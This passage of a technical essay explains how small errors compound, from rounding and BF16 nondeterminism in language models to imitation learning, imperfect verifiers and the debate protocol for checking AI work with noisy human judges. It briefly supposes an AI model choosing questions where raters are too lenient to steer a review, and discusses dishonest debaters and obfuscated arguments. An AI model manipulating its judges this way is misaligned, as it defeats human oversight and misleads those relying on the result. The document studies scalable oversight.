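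The figures roughly agree. The dropped digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so each update loses 0.00045 points on average, as Floyd calculated. At that rate, losing 574 points takes about 1.28 million updates, or about 2,800 a day over 22 months (some 460 trading days). The newspaper's figure of 20 points lost per month is too low for the whole period, when the loss averaged 26 points a month.

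Unbiased rounding would have added almost no error to the total. Rounding to the nearest thousandth leaves a typical error of 0.00029 per update, only slightly smaller than the average loss from truncation. But these errors mostly cancel, so after 1.28 million updates the total error would typically be 0.00029 × √1,280,000, or about a third of a point.

Even the rule taught in school, rounding a final 5 upward, would have let errors accumulate. One update in ten ends in a 5, so always rounding it up adds an average of 0.00005 points per update, or about 64 points over 1.28 million updates. An auditor checking one update would have found nothing wrong with either rule, since no error exceeded a thousandth of a point. The usual remedy is to round a final 5 to the nearest even digit.

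### Rounding errors in language models

Language models are a direct test of how tiny errors affect a long computation, because they use low-precision arithmetic and take their own earlier output as input. Most run in BF16, a 16-bit format with a unit roundoff of 0.0039, compared with 0.00000006 for the 32-bit format FP32, according to Higham's *Numerical Stability of Algorithms*. At this precision, the order of addition can change the result. Just above 1, the numbers BF16 can represent are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078.

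The order of additions can change between runs because servers process many users' requests together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the batch size determines how the chips split up their sums, so the same request can give slightly different numbers depending on which other requests arrive at that moment.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on four models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, two of them trained to reason at length. They used *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next *token* (a word or piece of a word), so the text should be the same every time. They ran each model on five sets of problems under 12 setups, which combined two types of chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes.

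On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the setups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The length of a typical answer varied by about 9,000 tokens in BF16. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy there had a standard deviation of only about one point. Much of the variation on AIME probably comes from the small number of problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger set, changes for better and worse largely cancel.

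Texts diverge where two tokens are nearly tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% under another. Once the chosen word differs, each run continues from a different text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware and found that 49% to 100% of answers diverged, depending on the model and task. For one small model, the median gap between the scores of the two leading tokens was about 0.00001 where texts split, against 5.9 in matched cases that stayed the same. For this model, the margin at the final choice distinguished the steps where the token changed, while the amount of error built up in earlier layers did not.

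Outputs can differ in text and still give the same result. When Du and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model write programs, only 26.2% of the texts matched exactly, but 97.6% of the programs had the same outcome when run. On grade-school mathematics, the model's answer changed between right and wrong for 19% of problems.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, observed the regimes of the recursion directly. At each step, the models read back a weighted average of all possible next tokens instead of a single chosen token, so small differences pass continuously from step to step. Depending on the settings, the loop either repeats itself or becomes chaotic. Jones ran 192 loops of each kind twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch. In 182 of the repeating loops, the two runs stayed within 1% of each other for all 1,500 steps, as expected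 when L is effectively below 1. In 190 of the chaotic loops, the two runs drifted further apart, at about the pace implied by their measured growth rates.

Jones also tested whether answers change less often when rounding errors cannot carry over from one step to the next. On two-digit additions in BF16, changing the batch altered 47% of a small model's answers. When each step instead started from the internal state of a reference run, so that rounding differences could not build up, only 0.8% changed. The 47% rate came from settings where the model usually answered wrongly. At a setting where it got 90 of 96 sums right, changing the batch altered no answers.

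### Where human judgments differ

Higham notes that the errors in a stability analysis can in principle come from any source. The recursion therefore applies to human error as long as someone can supply values for L and δ. A small bias has the same effect whether it comes from a chip or a rater. But three features of human judgment make L and δ harder to supply.

A rounding error changes a number slightly, but judgments are discrete, so a rater who calls a sound study flawed removes the whole study from a review. Losing the largest trial can move the pooled result more than a thousand small errors would. Working with probabilities allows for some smaller changes, because the chance of a yes can fall from 0.75 to 0.74. The resulting bound limits how often the final answer changes, which is less informative than a limit on how wrong it is. Greedy decoding also follows a smooth calculation with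 an all-or-nothing choice.

Human errors also have no known maximum size. A chip's designers can guarantee the error bound u for every operation before anyone runs a program, but a person may be confidently wrong on a question that looks just like the last hundred. Precision is also much easier to increase in a computer than in human judgment. Moving from BF16 to FP32 makes rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller and, according to Yuan and colleagues, doubles memory use and running time. The random error in a panel's average shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings, so reducing it by the same factor would take more than four billion times as many ratings.

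Finally, errors in human judgment can line up by design, which a chip's rounding errors seldom do, because someone with a stake in the result may choose the questions. Suppose raters' chances of accepting a study are off by 0.01, too high on some studies and too low on others at random. Over 1,000 studies, the expected number of acceptances is typically off by about 0.3. An AI model aiming for a review that favors caffeine, with information about the raters' habits, could choose 1,000 studies on which they are all too lenient, raising the expected number of acceptances by 10. Square-root growth is therefore a reasonable assumption only when nobody can select questions by the direction of the error, and even then raters with similar training may err together. When a model writes the plan or picks which step to dispute, the safe bound is proportional to T.

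## How errors accumulate in learned policies and verifiers

A model that learned its task from examples does well in situations that resemble its training data, but a single mistake can take it into a situation the data never covered, where it may make many more. Rounding errors are different, because one does not make the next larger, however far the computation has strayed.

Researchers have studied this effect mostly in *imitation learning*, where a model learns a task with many steps from an expert's demonstrations. The model's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its *policy*. The simplest method, *behavior cloning*, trains the model to predict the expert's recorded action from the situation. A cloned driving policy that drifts toward the edge of the road soon encounters views that are missing from careful drivers' recordings. Similarly, a model that clones skilled reviewers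 of the caffeine literature could copy the wrong exam score from a paper and then have to continue from a table that no skilled reviewer would have produced.

### From one mistake to a lost run

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy acts differently from the expert in a share ε of the situations that the expert meets. (This ε is closer to the wrong fraction φ than to the shift, because it is an average and ignores how bad each mistake is.) The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, according to a theorem that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010 and that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

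Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. Assume that the policy is lost after its first mistake and pays the full cost from then on. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs T − t + 1, so the expected extra cost is

Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1)

Each of the T terms is at most Tε, so the sum is at most T²ε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 steps and the sum itself is 4.9. If the policy got back on course immediately after each mistake, it would lose only 0.1 steps on average. For a task ten times as long, the sum is 368 steps, about 75 times as large.

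One factor of T counts the steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil. If only the final answer matters, a failed run adds at most 1 to the loss and the bound falls to Tε, which agrees with the earlier result that K is at most T. The bound holds even if the policy fails completely in unfamiliar situations, because the derivation already counts every step after the first mistake as lost.

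Some tasks come close to the worst case. Suppose a model labels the 100 rows of a trial's data as caffeine or placebo by deciding only whether each row belongs to the same group as the row above. One mistake reverses every later label until a second mistake corrects them. With ε = 0.001, the model mislabels 4.7 rows on average, which matches the formula for Kääriäinen's sequence-prediction example, which Ross and colleagues cite.

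### Recovering from a mistake

The harm a mistake does depends on whether anyone could still repair it. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Ross and colleagues prove that a policy's extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches.

The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time, like the proof that K ≤ T. At each replacement, the policy handles the earlier steps and the expert handles the later ones, so the cost changes only if the two choose different actions at that step, and then by at most u. Summing over the T replacements gives the bound uTε.

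For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.1 when u = 1 and at most 0.5 when a mistake takes five steps to repair. When no repair is possible, u can be as large as 100, and the bound returns to 10. In the caffeine review, a careful reviewer who takes over during screening can easily restore a wrongly excluded study, but one who takes over after the statistics are finished would have to redo them.

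Behavior cloning gives no control over the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues designed the DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm to fix this. It starts with a policy cloned from the expert. In each round, the current policy performs the task, the expert records the right action for every situation that came up, and these examples are added to the training data for the next policy. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. That rate may well be higher than 0.001, because one policy now has to handle both the expert's situations and those that earlier policies' mistakes led to.

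For a model that imitates human judgment, DAgger would mean asking people the questions that come up in the model's own runs, including the odd ones that follow its mistakes. This takes more work than using existing records of good reviews, and in some tasks it does not help at all. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that if a task has S possible situations and T steps, and the learner sees N demonstrations, then for every algorithm there is a task on which its loss is at least of order S·T²/N, even if it can consult the expert as it goes. With 1,000 situations and 100 steps, keeping the loss down to a single step could take about ten million demonstrations. In a situation that never came up during training, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads, and in the worst case it cannot recover from a wrong guess. Knowing where actions lead reduces T²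 to T^1.5 when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

### When length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the difficulty of learning long tasks from demonstrations alone came from how researchers had measured the error in training. For years these earlier results had suggested that the difficulty was inherent, but the analyses behind them counted the steps on which the policy disagreed with the expert. Foster and colleagues used the *log loss*, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to each of the expert's actions and sums it over the whole run. Language models already train on this loss.

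For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the policy loses at most

8R · log(2M/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, M is the number of candidate policies, and R is the most that a whole run can earn. T does not appear. Suppose only the final answer counts, so R = 1, and training chooses among a million candidate policies using 10,000 demonstrations. With 95% confidence, the loss is then at most 0.014, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, but not to its square.

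The proof uses the chance that the policy and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. The two act identically until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever one is acting. A policy that seldom disagrees with the expert on the expert's runs therefore seldom disagrees on its own, and distribution shift adds no further error. Longer demonstrations also contain more evidence, which training with the log loss uses. If the chance of a mistake somewhere in a run is fixed, and each faulty run contains only one, the error rate per step falls as 1/T. The T²ε bound is still correct, but treating ε as fixed while T grows was too pessimistic.

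Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. For a given number of demonstrations, performance relative to the expert stayed level or improved slightly as the task got longer. Length also made little difference in simplified language generation experiments, though those results were less clear.

The guarantee requires that one of the candidate policies match the expert exactly and that every step use the same parameters. If the policy can learn a separate rule for each step, M grows exponentially with T, so log M restores the factor of T, consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. For experts whose choices vary, as those of human judges do, the worst-case loss shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The loss still does not depend on T when only the final answer counts.

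### Continuous actions

A driver's steering angle can take any value, so a model will almost never reproduce it exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that the earlier guarantees fail here because they rely on exact agreement. A model can learn a smooth function on an interval to within 1/n from n samples and still be slightly wrong almost everywhere, so it will disagree with the driver at some point in a run with probability 1.

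Their main theorem concerns systems that look safe because the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. For any learning method that produces smooth, simple policies, there is such a system where the learned policy's error in use over T steps is at least of order 1.05^T times the best achievable training error, up to a fixed ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

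The proof uses two systems that look identical in the training data. Each has its own expert, whose corrections keep that system stable but would destabilize the other. A policy that copies the expert closely enough to do well on the training data will therefore destabilize one of the two. Both systems would remain stable under a policy that does nothing, but that policy would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that applying no control gave larger errors than the learned policies at first, but eventually smaller errors than any of them.

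The theorem does not cover more complex policies, which robotics has moved toward. One popular technique is *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a setting where errors can grow as 2^T over T steps if the policy uses only the current state. If the policy commits to k actions at a time, the bound is of order (k + 1)^(T/k). For k = 10 and T = 100, this reduces the factor from about 10^30 to about 10^10, which is still enormous. A policy that predicts its actions from earlier states gets the same reduction without chunking.

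Measurements suggest that learned policies seldom correct their own errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) follows single errors forward from individual states and reports that few states are clearly stable and that errors commonly grow where the rate could be determined. It recommends training policies on deviations they must recover from, as DAgger does. Yes-or-no judgments avoid the exponential lower bound because they are discrete, but a plan that passes along a number, such as a running estimate of caffeine's effect, is closer to the robot's situation.

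### When no available model is right

The horizon-free guarantee also requires that some candidate policy match the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when none does, for instance because the model is too small or the expert saw information that the model lacks. The paper measures the gap between two ways of producing text by the *Hellinger distance*, which limits how much the average quality of their texts, scored from 0 to 1, can differ.

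If the best model in the class is at distance 0.01 from the expert, training on next-token prediction with the log loss can select a model whose squared distance is larger by a factor of order T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. The distance then grows as √T, to about 0.1 for texts of 100 tokens and about 1 for texts of 10,000, ignoring constants. More data does not help, because the worse model scores better on the training objective even with unlimited examples.

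Changing the objective helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that adds up a separate loss for each token has a factor of order T in the worst case. A different estimator avoids this growth, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they also show that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the factor for one simple class of models. With only two possible tokens, extra computation can reduce it from T to T/k for any fixed k.

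How error grows with the length of a run therefore depends on whether training can bring the chance that the model ever disagrees with the expert during the run close to zero. A model that never disagrees with the expert never reaches unfamiliar situations. Training can achieve this if the answers are discrete, the steps share one set of parameters, and some available model behaves exactly like the expert. If any of these conditions fails, a longer task may require more data or a more accurate model. When the model imitates human judgment, an exact match with the expert is probably the condition least likely to hold, because raters draw on experience and context that are missing from the model's input.

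### A slightly wrong judge at every step

So far the model has imitated the person who carries out the task. A model can also imitate the person who judges the work, and its judgments can guide a separate generator. A *process verifier* scores partial solutions so that the generator can drop a bad line of argument early. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows how small errors in these scores can accumulate, and how using the same scores differently prevents this.

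The ideal score for a partial solution is its *value*, the average quality of the complete solutions that the generator would produce from it. With exact values, the generator can pick each next token with probability proportional to the token's usual probability times the value of the text with that token added. The finished texts then have exactly the intended distribution, in which each text's usual probability is weighted by its quality. Exact values usually take too much computation, so developers train a verifier to estimate them from sample completions.

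Suppose a generator writes strings of T letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. A partial string with no c and k letters still to come has a value of (2/3)^k. The intended output is a random string of a's and b's, half of each on average. Now suppose the verifier overrates by 10% every partial string that ends in the letter a, and scores all others correctly.

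At each step the generator now picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. Finished strings still contain no *c*'s, but they have too many *a*'s on average. In strings of 100 letters, the average number of *a*'s rises from 50 to 52.4, an increase smaller than the ordinary variation between strings. In strings of 10,000, it rises from 5,000 to 5,238, or nearly five standard deviations. The *total variation distance* between the correct and actual distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give any event, grows from 0.19 at length 100 to 0.55 at length 1,000 and 0.98 at length 10,000. In general, for strings of length T, this distance grows roughly in proportion to √T times the verifier's relative error until it nears its maximum of 1.

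The verifier's scores contain enough information to avoid this compounding. The string "aaaa" is overrated by only 10% in total, because the error depends only on the last letter. But the generator applies the 10% bonus at every step and never rechecks earlier choices against later scores. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the scores are *consistent*, meaning that they are exact values for some other standard of quality. Training a verifier by ordinary regression doesn't guarantee consistent scores.

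In a second example, the verifier's only fault is that its score lags one digit behind. The generator writes zeros and ones, and the intended distribution has a one in 73% of positions. Because the score reflects every digit except the newest, it can't guide the choice of that digit, and the generator writes ones only half the time. The next score shows whether the digit was a good choice, but by then the generator is already choosing the next one.

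**A generator that can go back.** The remedy is an algorithm called VGB, which lets the generator delete tokens as well as add them. It treats partial texts as points on a tree and takes a random walk among them:

- With probability 1/2, the walk stays where it is, a technical device that makes the mathematics work.
- Otherwise it moves to a neighboring text, either by adding a token or by deleting the last one.
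- The weight for adding a token is the token's usual probability times the verifier's score for the longer text.
- The weight for deleting is the verifier's score for the current text.

If a string ends in b and has score v, adding an a or a b multiplies its true value by 1.5. The weight for adding an a is therefore 1/3 × 1.1 × 1.5v, or 0.55v, against 0.5v for a b and zero for a c. The weight for deleting the last letter is v, but it would be 1.1v if the string ended in a. The verifier's bias raises the weights for adding an a and for deleting it afterward by 10% each, and the two effects cancel in the long run. This method extends an algorithm that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for a similar problem in approximate counting.

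Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if finished texts can be checked exactly and every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + εᵥ of the true value, the walk can produce texts of any length whose distribution is as close as desired to the intended one. A less accurate verifier slows the walk but does not change the distribution it approaches. The time bound includes a factor of (1 + εᵥ)⁴, which is about 1.5 for a 10% error and 16 for an error of a factor of two. The bound also grows with text length as T³, or T² with a small modification, so long texts take much more computation. By comparison, generating whole strings until one contains no c would take about 4 × 10^17 attempts at length 100.

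Few tasks that depend on human judgment have an exact final check. Without one, VGB cannot reach the intended distribution, but it still offers a weaker guarantee that most good texts keep a reasonable chance of appearing. This guarantee only requires the verifier's error to be small on average over good solutions, meaning that neither the ratio of score to value nor its inverse is large on average. A verifier that scores good partial solutions near zero does not meet this condition, and a model would behave this way if it had learned from raters who reject every trial without a separate control group.

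Rohatgi and colleagues first trained a verifier on the a, b, c task. VGB's output was closer to the intended distribution than the ordinary method's, and its advantage grew with length. They then used a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, to write test cases for a Python function, and compared the distribution of test-case lengths with the intended one. Across 1,000 valid test cases, VGB's average error was 69.8, against 92.2 for the ordinary method. The two methods did about equally well on the types of objects tested and the number of distinct test cases.

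In another task, the same model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter e, guided only by a rule that rejects any text containing one. Standard decoding often avoids the letter but stops making sense, because it starts a phrase that has no good ending without an e. VGB can back out of such phrases, and GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated its sentences more coherent. These tests involved small models and short texts, and VGB generally needed more computation. None of the tests used a verifier trained on human judgments.

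### What later work adds

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) supports the diagnosis. It analyzes generators that follow a verifier step by step without going back. Its bound is informative only if the verifier's inconsistency from one step to the next is below 1/(2T) for T steps, or 0.0005 for 1,000 steps. A human judge needs the same order of accuracy for the most fragile plans.

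*Particle filtering* can also protect against accumulating errors, without deleting tokens. The generator develops many partial solutions in parallel, and at each stage it copies those with good scores and drops the others. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves that this method achieves strong guarantees under the same assumptions about the verifier as VGB, and that VGB is in a sense equivalent to one form of it. In both methods, a later score can undo an earlier choice. A human-guided plan could likewise allow a return to an excluded study when the remaining studies make the exclusion look odd.

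*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the approach to generators with continuous outputs. In a test with two-dimensional data, a less accurate verifier slowed the method down, but the final accuracy was about the same at every error level.

Another option is to score only finished answers. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) considers a verifier whose score for every complete answer is within a factor of e^δ of the ideal score. If answers are weighted by their scores, the relative odds of any two answers change by a factor of at most e^(2δ). With δ = 0.1, the change is at most 22% however long the answers are, because the verifier scores each answer only once. The difficulty is finding good answers to score, which is why generators use step-by-step guidance.

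A verifier's decisions can also change the inputs it sees later. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes soundness mistakes, in which the verifier accepts a bad step, from completeness mistakes, in which it rejects a good one. After a wrong rejection, the generator tries something else, so later inputs may differ from anything in the verifier's training data. As with DAgger, training the verifier on the reasoning that results from its own decisions is therefore safer.

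### Judging steps or only outcomes

Scoring every step (*process supervision*) requires far more human labor than scoring only the result (*outcome supervision*). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a regulatory compliance assistant that reasons in 12 steps, which needs 12 expert labels under process supervision and one under outcome supervision. The usual argument for the extra labor is that a single verdict on a long run does little to show which step was wrong.

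Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the disadvantage of outcome supervision is smaller than it seems. Their method finds step scores whose sums best fit the known totals, and then trains on those scores as if people had supplied them. The error in predicting a new policy's total reward is at most of order

T^1.5 · √(C · log(M) / n)

where n is the number of scored runs and M is now the number of candidate scoring rules. C measures *coverage*: the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some situation more often than the policy that produced the data.

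Suppose the old policy chose at random between two options at each of 100 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. The new policy is twice as likely to take that option at any single step. Jia and colleagues show that this factor of 2 is the relevant one, as long as the situation at each step does not depend on the earlier choices. Before this result, the obvious analysis compared whole runs, which gave a factor that was far too large. The new policy's exact sequence of 100 choices is 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely as it was under the old policy.

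A score that is too high early in a run can cancel one that is too low later, so a run's total can be accurate even when the scores for its steps are not. The proof therefore relies on different runs passing through the same situation. Each beginning then occurs with many different endings, and errors can cancel in all these combinations only if the error in each half is nearly constant.

This condition is a serious limitation for language models. If the situation includes the full text so far, two runs that differ at the start can never reach the same situation later, and Jia and colleagues note that covering single steps then amounts to covering whole runs. The result is more promising for a review that keeps only a short table of its progress after each stage. Even then, under the bound, the number of scored runs needed could grow as T³, a factor of a million for 100 steps, though the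 true requirement may be much smaller.

Developers can also derive step scores from outcomes by finishing the task many times from each point. Jia and colleagues prove that the right score is the *advantage*, or how much an action improves the expected final result over the policy's average from that point. Advantages along a run add up, on average, to the policy's total improvement, so a policy that maximizes them also maximizes the true reward. Scoring each step by the expected final result itself can favor the wrong policy, because the sum counts the same future success many times.

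*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that maximizing step scores leads to the best outcomes exactly when no inferior action ties with or beats the best ones on total future step score. A small error in the scores therefore does no harm until it breaks this condition. Training that pushes a model toward the errors themselves is a separate problem.

There is some experimental evidence that training a model to judge outcomes can also teach it to find wrong steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards models only for judging correctly whether a whole solution succeeds, then tests whether they can find the first wrong step. On AI agents' tasks, accuracy rose by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two models trained to reason at length and by 2.5 for one that was not. The gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics, where judging the answer usually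 means checking each line. Agents often fail because they never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence. A human labeling the run step by step could also miss such a failure, since every step the agent took may look reasonable.

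## Checking one disputed step in a debate with noisy judges

Debate is a compromise between scoring every step of a long run and scoring only the result. An opposing AI model chooses a single step, and people judge it. Complexity theorists know how a weak verifier can check the work of one powerful, untrusted machine, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems fail when the computation consults a black box such as human judgment. Debate avoids this problem by having two machines compete.

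Debater A writes out the whole transcript, debater B points to one step, and the judge checks that step against the earlier results it depends on. If the judge always gave the same answer to the same question, this one human judgment would be enough, however long the transcript. Any objection would fail if every step were right, but if A's final answer were wrong, at least one step would have to be wrong, and an honest B could find it.

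This procedure fails when the judge's answers are random. If raters disagree about a study, either answer is acceptable, so A could pick the convenient one every time and B would have nothing to object to. A therefore has to commit to a probability for each answer and let a random draw choose between them.

### The protocol

A claims that the plan ends in yes with probability at least 2/3, and B disputes it. Let d be 150K, rounded up. At each of the T steps:

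1. A states a probability p̂ that the answer is yes, given the earlier results that the step depends on.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If what remains is at most p̂, the answer is yes.
3. B accepts the step or stops the debate.

If B stops the debate, the judge collects 192d² · log 100 fresh answers to the disputed question and compares the fraction that are yes with p̂. A loses if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise. If B never stops the debate, the last answer in the transcript is the verdict.

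In the caffeine review, A might state a probability of 0.75 that a person would find a clear flaw in a study. If the debaters' random numbers are 0.62 and 0.91, they add up to 1.53, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.53. This is below 0.75, so the transcript records a flaw and the study drops out of the review. The draw is fair as long as one of the debaters picks at random, so a dishonest debater cannot control the result. To keep the numbers secret, the protocol gets them from separate copies of the models that cannot communicate, a technique called *cross-examination*.

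If B objects, the raters see the flaw that A described, with the relevant passages from the study, and say whether they agree. They need nothing else from the review. B can dispute the stated probability but not the result of the random draw, so if A correctly states 0.75 and the draw keeps the study, the study stays in.

### How K sets the tolerance

Some errors in A's probabilities always go unchallenged, because the judge's sample and B's estimate are both slightly off. An honest B stops the debate only when A's figure differs from B's estimate by at least 1/(2d), twice the judge's tolerance, since the judge might reject an objection to anything smaller. Because B's estimate has its own error, the proof allows for unchallenged errors of up to 3/(4d), which is 0.005 for K = 1.

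Because the draws are fair, a debate that B never stops is an exact run of the plan with a slightly different judge, whose probabilities are the ones A stated. The unnoticed errors therefore act as a backward error, and the Lipschitz condition limits how much they can change the final answer. The judge's tolerance of 1/(4d) alone would allow a change of K/(4d), or 1/600. Errors of 3/(4d) allow a change of 1/200, which the proof rounds up to K/d, or 1/150. This limit is the same for every plan because the tolerance shrinks as K grows.

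The rest of the proof adds up the error probabilities. If the correct answer is no, the plan itself outputs yes with probability at most 1/3. Unnoticed errors add 1/150. The chance that A states a badly wrong probability and still wins adds at most 1/25, and the chance that B objects by mistake adds 1/50, for a total of 2/5.

This figure is the protocol's *soundness*. When the right answer is no, an honest B keeps the chance of a yes verdict at or below 2/5, whatever A does. The *completeness* is 3/5, so when the right answer is yes, an honest A gets a yes verdict with probability at least 3/5, whatever B does. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. According to the theorem, an honest debater needs time of order K²T log T. The judge needs order K² human answers and time of order K² + l log T, where l is the length of a question. Repeating the debate about 130 times and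 taking the majority verdict would raise 60% reliability to 99%.

The printed proof does not cover two cases. First, it treats A's stated probabilities as those of a single judge, which works only if no question repeats within a run. Suppose a plan asks the same even-odds question a million times and reports yes only if the first half-million answers contain at least 1,500 more yeses than the second. With any judge whose probability stays fixed, the result is no at least 99.8% of the time, so K = 1 is more than enough. But A can state 0.5025 throughout the first half and 0.4975 throughout the second. An honest B would accept these probabilities, and the result would be yes about 98% of the time. The second case is mechanical steps, which raise a similar problem because K limits only the effect of changes in the judge. Both problems are easy to fix. The plan can number its questions so that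 none repeats, which gives a plan like this one a much larger K, and A can be required to state a probability of exactly 0 or 1 on mechanical steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the theorem and its proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step. In the code that Irving (2023) posted in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, each player receives the whole transcript so far, so no two steps look the same. The formal version takes its random numbers from outside instead of from the debaters, and its constants differ from the printed ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise trusting the formal constants if in doubt. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's description, explains that the formalization covers correctness and that the only resource it counts is questions to the judge. The formalization also appears to define K for one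 input at a time, so the K for a literature with a clear majority need not reflect the sensitivity of an evenly split one.

### The price in human ratings

For K = 1, d is 150, and settling one dispute takes 192 × 22,500 × log 100 ratings from the judge. The proof's error bounds require the natural logarithm, so log 100 is about 4.6 and the total is about 19.9 million ratings.

The printed constants call for more ratings than necessary because they make the judge's sample accurate to within 1/(1,200K). Relaxing this to 1/(100K) and using a sharper standard bound on sampling error reduces the requirement to about 23,000K² ratings and raises the soundness only from 0.40 to 0.44. The table applies both versions to the earlier plans with about 1,000 judgments.

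| Plan | K | Ratings per dispute, printed constants | Ratings per dispute, relaxed constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last judgment decides | 1 | 20 million | 23,000 |
| Majority with a clear margin | 2.3 | 105 million | 120,000 |
| Majority at even odds | 25 | 12 billion | 14 million |
| All must be yes | 1,000 | 20 trillion | 23 billion |

In every row, having people answer all 1,000 questions would take fewer ratings than the debate. It takes T ratings and gives the right answer with probability above 2/3, which is slightly better than the debate. Debate needs fewer ratings only when a constant times K² is less than T, so K has to grow more slowly than √T. With K = 1, that happens above about 20 million questions under the printed constants and 23,000 under the relaxed ones. A typical Cochrane review has about 12,000 citations to screen, which is below both thresholds. For a majority at even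 odds, K² is about 0.64T, so the number of ratings debate needs grows in proportion to T and never drops below it.

These rating counts are per dispute, and a debate that B never stops needs no ratings. If B stopped 1% of debates during training, the average under the relaxed constants would be 230 ratings per debate for K = 1. Training might also work with much noisier verdicts, because random mistakes partly average out over many debates, but the theorem does not cover that.

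Disputes would take far fewer ratings to settle if the reference judge were defined as a random member of a fixed panel of 200 people who each answer consistently. Two hundred ratings, one from each member, would then give the exact probability, whatever K is. But the guarantee would apply only to that panel, and the Cochrane comparisons suggest that another competent panel could differ from it by far more than the protocol's tolerance.

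The researcher can also leave the plan to A. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the theorem to this case with the same amount of work. A writes a plan and justifies each step, and the debate then covers a fixed set of instructions, starting with a check that every step is clearly correct. Read strictly, that instruction is an all-must-be-yes rule. For a sound plan with 20 steps that raters always approve, K would be at least 20, and settling one dispute would take about 8 billion ratings under the printed constants or 9 million under the relaxed ones. A rule that tolerated an occasional doubtful step would probably need far fewer ratings, but it would also let some bad plans through.

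### What the guarantee takes for granted

With K = 1 and the printed constants, the honest debater, A, must predict human judgment to within 1/1,200 of the true probability at every step. In the proof, for a run of 1,000 steps, A gets this accuracy by simulating a person's answer about 50 million times per step, though a language model could state a probability directly. Bias is the harder problem. If A honestly believes that 72% of raters would see a flaw but the true figure is 75%, A loses when B stops the debate and the ratings come back at 75%.

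A wider tolerance would protect honest debaters from this, but it would also protect dishonest ones. If each debater's predictions can be off by 0.03 and the judge's sample by another 0.03, errors of up to about 0.15 can go unchallenged. The guarantee then holds only for plans with K of about 1 or less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to debaters who know the judge only approximately.

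B also has to be able to find A's errors. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him great power through a few key phrases. The legislators who voted for the laws did not notice. A debate over such a draft would need an opponent who knew as much law as Moses did.

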